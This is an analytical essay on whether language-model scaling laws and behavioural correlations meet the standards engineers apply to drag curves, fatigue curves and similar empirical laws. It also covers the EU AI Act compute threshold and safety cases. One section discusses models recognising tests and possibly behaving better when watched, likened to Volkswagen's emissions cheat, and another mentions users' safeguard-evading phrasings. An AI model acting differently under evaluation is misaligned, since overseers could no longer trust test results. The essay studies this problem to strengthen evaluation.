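Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the issue in conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November and December 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy along fairly smooth curves. He had earlier predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could come too abruptly for such figures to show it beforehand. He objected that people looking back can always find some quantity that changed smoothly,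 and that a smooth fall in loss doesn't let anyone predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

Christiano had a reason for his trend lines. He argued that because many firms are trying, someone will probably build a slightly worse but already quite profitable system before anyone builds an extremely profitable one. In Norton's terms, this is a local fact that supports the induction. It supports smooth curves for revenue and investment better than forecasts of particular abilities, since competition doesn't determine which skill a larger model will acquire next. Later forecasters of downstream tasks also ran into the problem Yudkowsky raised in his objection about loss.

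Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an example of an abrupt change in 2008. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer made only a small difference until the chain reaction could sustain itself. The neutron count climbed ever more steeply, so Fermi plotted a quantity that varied inversely with it and that, according to theory, would fall to zero at the critical size. He extended that line and predicted the critical point to within about a layer. People can therefore predict a sudden change by extrapolation if they have a theory that identifies the right quantity to plot, but forecasters of AI abilities have no agreed quantity of this kind.

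The two men also recorded different probabilities that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, although neither solved the hardest problem. This result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and both men had thought it unlikely.

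## Do language-model correlations meet the standards engineers apply to theirs?

Engineers can rely on drag curves and fatigue curves without fully explaining them because they know, for example, which quantities matter, what range the tests covered and how widely the results scattered. The table compares two engineering laws with two kinds of law about language models on eight points of this sort, several of which overlap with the NRC's criteria for boiling correlations. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and behavioural regularities vary a lot.

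| | Variables all listed | Units carry over | Object unchanged | Scatter published | Held-out tests | Domain stated | Tests represent use | Failure gives warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag coefficient of a sphere | Yes, with roughness and stream turbulence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No, but engineers know where the drop lies |
| Fatigue curve of a welded joint | Mostly | Yes, though size matters | Within a specification | Yes | Some | Yes | Partly | Usually, as a crack |
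| Loss scaling law | No | Only with the same tokenizer and text | Within one training recipe | Rarely | Some, very accurate | Rarely | For loss only | During a run |
| Behavioural regularity | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Some | Rarely | Doubtful | Often not |

### Variables and units

Besides the number of parameters and tokens, a language model's loss depends on the text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the network's design and the training settings. These other factors usually enter the formula only through its fitted constants.

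The training text is the hardest of these to deal with. A developer can keep every word of it, which is a better record than a metallurgist has of a batch of steel, but a formula needs the text reduced to a few numbers. Nikuradse did this for pipe roughness by using sand of known grain size. Text has no accepted equivalent, and *thoughts on learning mechanics* says that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". One candidate is Cagnetta and colleagues' measure of how quickly the connection between words weakens with distance. If the power law itself comes from the structure of the data, as *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) also argues, the usual formula leaves out the most important variable.

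Units are a problem too. A drag coefficient of 0.45 means the same in water as in air, but a loss of 0.80 means little to someone who doesn't know the tokenizer. Suppose two models each give a 1,200-byte passage a probability of e^(−240). One splits the passage into 300 tokens, so its loss is 240/300, or 0.80. The other splits it into 400 tokens, and its loss is 0.60. The second model looks much better, although the two predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the length in bytes removes the difference:

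bits per byte = 240 / (1,200 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that AI developers agree on limits to development based partly on loss, which he calls log-perplexity. He gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft then reported 0.819 for one of its own models. The figures are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer. Microsoft's head of AI suggested that developers with other tokenizers use bits per byte.

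Bits per byte would still depend on the text being predicted. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own code and got 0.91, far below the minimum of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for their mixture of mostly ordinary prose. The figures differ because code is easier to predict and because the models use different tokenizers.

### A changing object

Language models are less stable subjects for empirical laws than spheres or steel. A smooth sphere is the same now as when Prandtl fastened a wire to one in 1914, and a grade of steel has a specification, although batches that meet it can differ. Developers of language models change the network, the data and the training methods from one generation to the next, often without publishing the details, so a correlation fitted to one generation may not hold for the next. Even *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which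 is optimistic about finding such laws, describes loss as predictable "within an architectural family".

A law that predicts ability from loss is more vulnerable to these changes than the loss law itself. As thezvi points out, loss on OpenAI's plot hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the models improved a great deal, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. A fit of ability to loss up to GPT-4 would therefore have predicted almost no progress. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, since teaching a model to reason step by step doesn't lower its loss.

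### Cheap experiments and missing scatter

In some respects language models are much easier to study than steel. A fatigue specimen breaks only once, but a researcher can train a small network many times, save copies during training, and return to one of them to change a single setting. Nobody can fully specify a weld, but *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that neural networks and their training are in principle fully specified.

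The fitted ranges are also wide. Kaplan and colleagues' models spanned six powers of ten in size, about as many as the drag curve covers in Reynolds number. The tests behind the old rule for concrete beams covered little more than one power of ten in depth. But a wide range in one variable does not protect against an error in another, and all of Kaplan and colleagues' models shared the warmup that distorted their 2020 advice.

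Researchers have used these advantages to test forecasts on new runs, sometimes with excellent results. They have less often used them to report how uncertain a forecast is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticized earlier extrapolations for not estimating their uncertainty. It proposed a network that learns from many example curves and predicts a range of continuations for a new one. Other researchers have since published ranges too.

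Such a range can't include the scatter between large models, because a developer usually trains only one. A fatigue engineer with only one specimen would likewise have no standard deviation from which to calculate a margin. The scatter within one finished model is much easier to measure, since a developer can ask it the same question thousands of times. If she asks 3,000 different questions and sees no harmful answer, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, by the same calculation that lets a reactor engineer use the lowest of 59 test results. At 100 million questions a day, that rate would still allow up to 100,000 harmful answers a day.

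Even this modest statement assumes that users' questions come from the same population as hers.

### What users type

A boiling correlation has a permitted range of pressures, but what people type into a chatbot has no such range. A program could refuse prompts longer than any in the tests, or prompts in an untested language, but a short question in plain English can still be unlike anything the developer tried. Le Corre and colleagues could draw a boundary around their data because they had five input variables, but nobody knows which variables, or how many, would describe a conversation.

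Users also look for gaps in a model's safeguards. A reactor enters the part of a boiling correlation's domain where the correlation is unsafe only when an operating plan or a disturbance takes it there, but a person who finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguards can use it every day and tell others about it. The share of test questions that cause trouble is therefore a poor guide to the share of real ones that will.

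### When the model may recognise the test

Unlike steel, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the test reaches it as text that often looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. Given a random test transcript and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

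Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and deliberately left open whether models act on that recognition. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed how safely models behaved. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which the gap in compliance exceeded 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual.

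Evaluation results could be wrong in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Evaluators can't allow for this with a safety margin, because they don't know which way to correct.

Some evaluators already treat the problem as serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its own model produced such remarks in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in one group of tests, which was designed to break through the model's safeguards. The comparison is a sensible check, although, as the report acknowledges, a model can recognise a test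 without mentioning it.

Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run cleanly during them. Researchers discovered the higher emissions in normal driving by measuring exhaust on the road. Sampling a language model's behaviour in real use is the nearest equivalent to road testing, but it comes after release and raises privacy concerns.

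### Warnings and margins

A welded joint usually cracks before it breaks, so an inspector has a chance to act. Similarly, if a training run's loss drifts away from the forecast, the developer can stop the run and lose only money. Changes in abilities and behaviour give less warning. Emergent misalignment, for example, does not show up in the loss during fine-tuning.

Pachocki expects new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. A limit on loss would work like a limit on stress, with a margin before the value at which trouble starts. To set the margin, developers would need to know what trouble they were trying to avoid and how much the critical value varies between models, and they know neither. Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. His proposal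 might still be useful as a trigger for closer examination, which requires less precision.

### Moore's law, planets and aeroplanes

Nathan Garland, an applied mathematician, argued in 2025 that neural scaling laws resemble Moore's law more than they resemble the similarity laws of aerodynamics. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The trend lasted for decades partly because companies planned their investments around it, and no law of nature required it to continue.

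The comparison with aerodynamics supports Garland. An engineer can apply a drag measurement from one smooth sphere to another at the same Reynolds number without fitting a curve. But two language models with the same number of parameters and tokens can have different losses, and there is no known group of quantities that guarantees equal losses when it is the same for both models.

Moore's law is an imperfect comparison for loss laws because it tracks progress over calendar time, as METR's time horizon trend does, whereas a researcher can test a loss law this month by training a larger model. The history of chips also doesn't show that unexplained laws fail first. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues gave a physical argument for why smaller transistors need not run hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching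 rate. If length and voltage both shrink by a factor of 0.7, capacitance shrinks by the same factor and the switching rate can rise by a factor of 1.4. Power and area then both halve, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. This explained rule broke down in the mid-2000s, when lower voltages began to let too much current leak through the transistors, but the number of components on a chip, the subject of Moore's unexplained law, kept growing for years.

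*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* offers more flattering relatives. Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm all found laws that others explained only later, and it suggests that the predictability of loss points to a simple explanation still to be found. That may be so, but the list contains only laws that survived. In the eighteenth century Johann Titius and Johann Bode gave a formula for the distances of the planets from the sun:

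distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

with the earth's distance as 1. It put the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6, and when astronomers discovered Uranus it was at 19.2. The gap at 2.8 turned out to contain the asteroid Ceres. For the planet after Uranus, the formula gives 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. Astronomers in 1801 had two successful forecasts outside the original data, which is more than most scaling laws have, and the formula still failed at the next step.

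### Can anyone refute the scaling hypothesis?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the weak version easy to refute, since loss might stop falling, but the strong version impossible to refute, because it doesn't name the abilities or the point at which they will appear. Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is a good example of what they object to, since any impressive new ability at about that loss would seem to confirm it.

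The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. Formulas like that of Hoffmann and colleagues include a minimum loss, so if a curve flattens early, a researcher may just raise her estimate of the minimum. She can be proved wrong only if she fixes the constants beforehand, as Marin did. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions in this way for claims about abilities too.

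They also call the weak version uninteresting unless lower loss brings greater ability. This undervalues it, because a company can use a law about loss alone to decide how to divide its computing budget between parameters and training text.

People who do well on one kind of reasoning problem tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can treat an IQ score as a measure of something general. Journalists have given language models IQ scores too. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's better argument is that models' results don't show the same pattern of correlations, so the score is a poor guide to how a model will do elsewhere. A test question can therefore represent a narrower range of uses when a model answers it than when a person does.

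### A compute threshold in European law

The European Union's AI Act bases a legal presumption on the correlation between training compute and capability. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

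In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider training compute the best measure available before a model is in use. A developer can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and small companies rarely reach the threshold because that much compute is expensive.

They acknowledge that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and is unreliable for individual tasks. The correlation has also weakened as developers gain more ability from later training and from letting models reason longer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model after the initial stage of training.

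The scaling laws show no regime change at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though an engineer would look for one near a legal limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute trains a model with about 290 billion parameters. The refitted 2022 formula, applied far beyond its data, predicts a loss of 1.91 for such a model, and ten times the compute lowers it only to 1.88.

The best threshold also depends on what the law is for. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 needs an eighth of that in 2026 and falls outside the rule, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising it to 10²⁶, because regulators can examine only so many models and should concentrate on the most advanced 10 or 20. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year.

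Others also want the threshold changed. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that it may soon be a poor proxy for risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher one to spare local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

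These criticisms would make the threshold unacceptable as a safety limit like the one for boiling in a reactor. But it only decides which models get a closer look, and a crude correlation is good enough for that if someone keeps it up to date, because the Act allows for mistakes in both directions. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

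### Frameworks for judging credibility

Most existing frameworks for assessing a model's credibility draw on experience and expert judgement, so they may miss a kind of error nobody has met before. Kaizer, who also chairs ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, wants a framework that doesn't depend on updating a list of past mistakes, so *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model. The assessor asks whether the evidence supports each one. Some are assumptions engineers had never written down because they seemed too obvious.

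He also treats a physics-based model as a special case of a model fitted to data, where people know more about the model than they could learn from the current data. On this view, an explanation is extra evidence that the assessor can weigh alongside the rest.

The framework covers only models that predict physical values, so it doesn't apply to chatbots. But its method suggests what a similar framework for chatbots would need. Engineers never had to write down the assumption that steel behaves the same in a test as in use. For a language model, someone would have to state that assumption and look for evidence.

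Other industries collect such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a longer-term aim.

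### What a behavioural correlation would have to state

Suppose a bank wants to let a language model answer customers' questions about fees. Its engineers notice that the model makes more false statements in longer conversations, and they fit a curve that predicts the error rate from the number of messages. Before the bank relies on the curve, the engineers would need to record several things alongside it.

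A language-model correlation that met these standards would have to name the exact version of the model, its instructions and any tools it can use, because changing any of these may change the curve. It would also have to give the lengths of the shortest and longest conversations in the data, the languages, and how the engineers chose the conversations. A random sample of real conversations would be best, partly because they look less like tests. The engineers should also leave some conversations out of the fit and publish the average error on those, along with an upper limit.

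The definition of an error needs the same care. If another model judges the answers, its mistakes affect the measured error rate. If the judge flags 3 answers in 1,000 as false, but is known to wrongly flag 2 in every 1,000 correct answers, then about two of those three flags are mistakes. The true error rate is about 1 in 1,000, provided the judge catches every real error.

Finally, the bank would need to know when to stop trusting the curve. Its engineers could check a fresh sample after every update, but a small sample reveals only large changes. If the error rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, they need about 300 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. They would need many thousands to notice that the rate had doubled.
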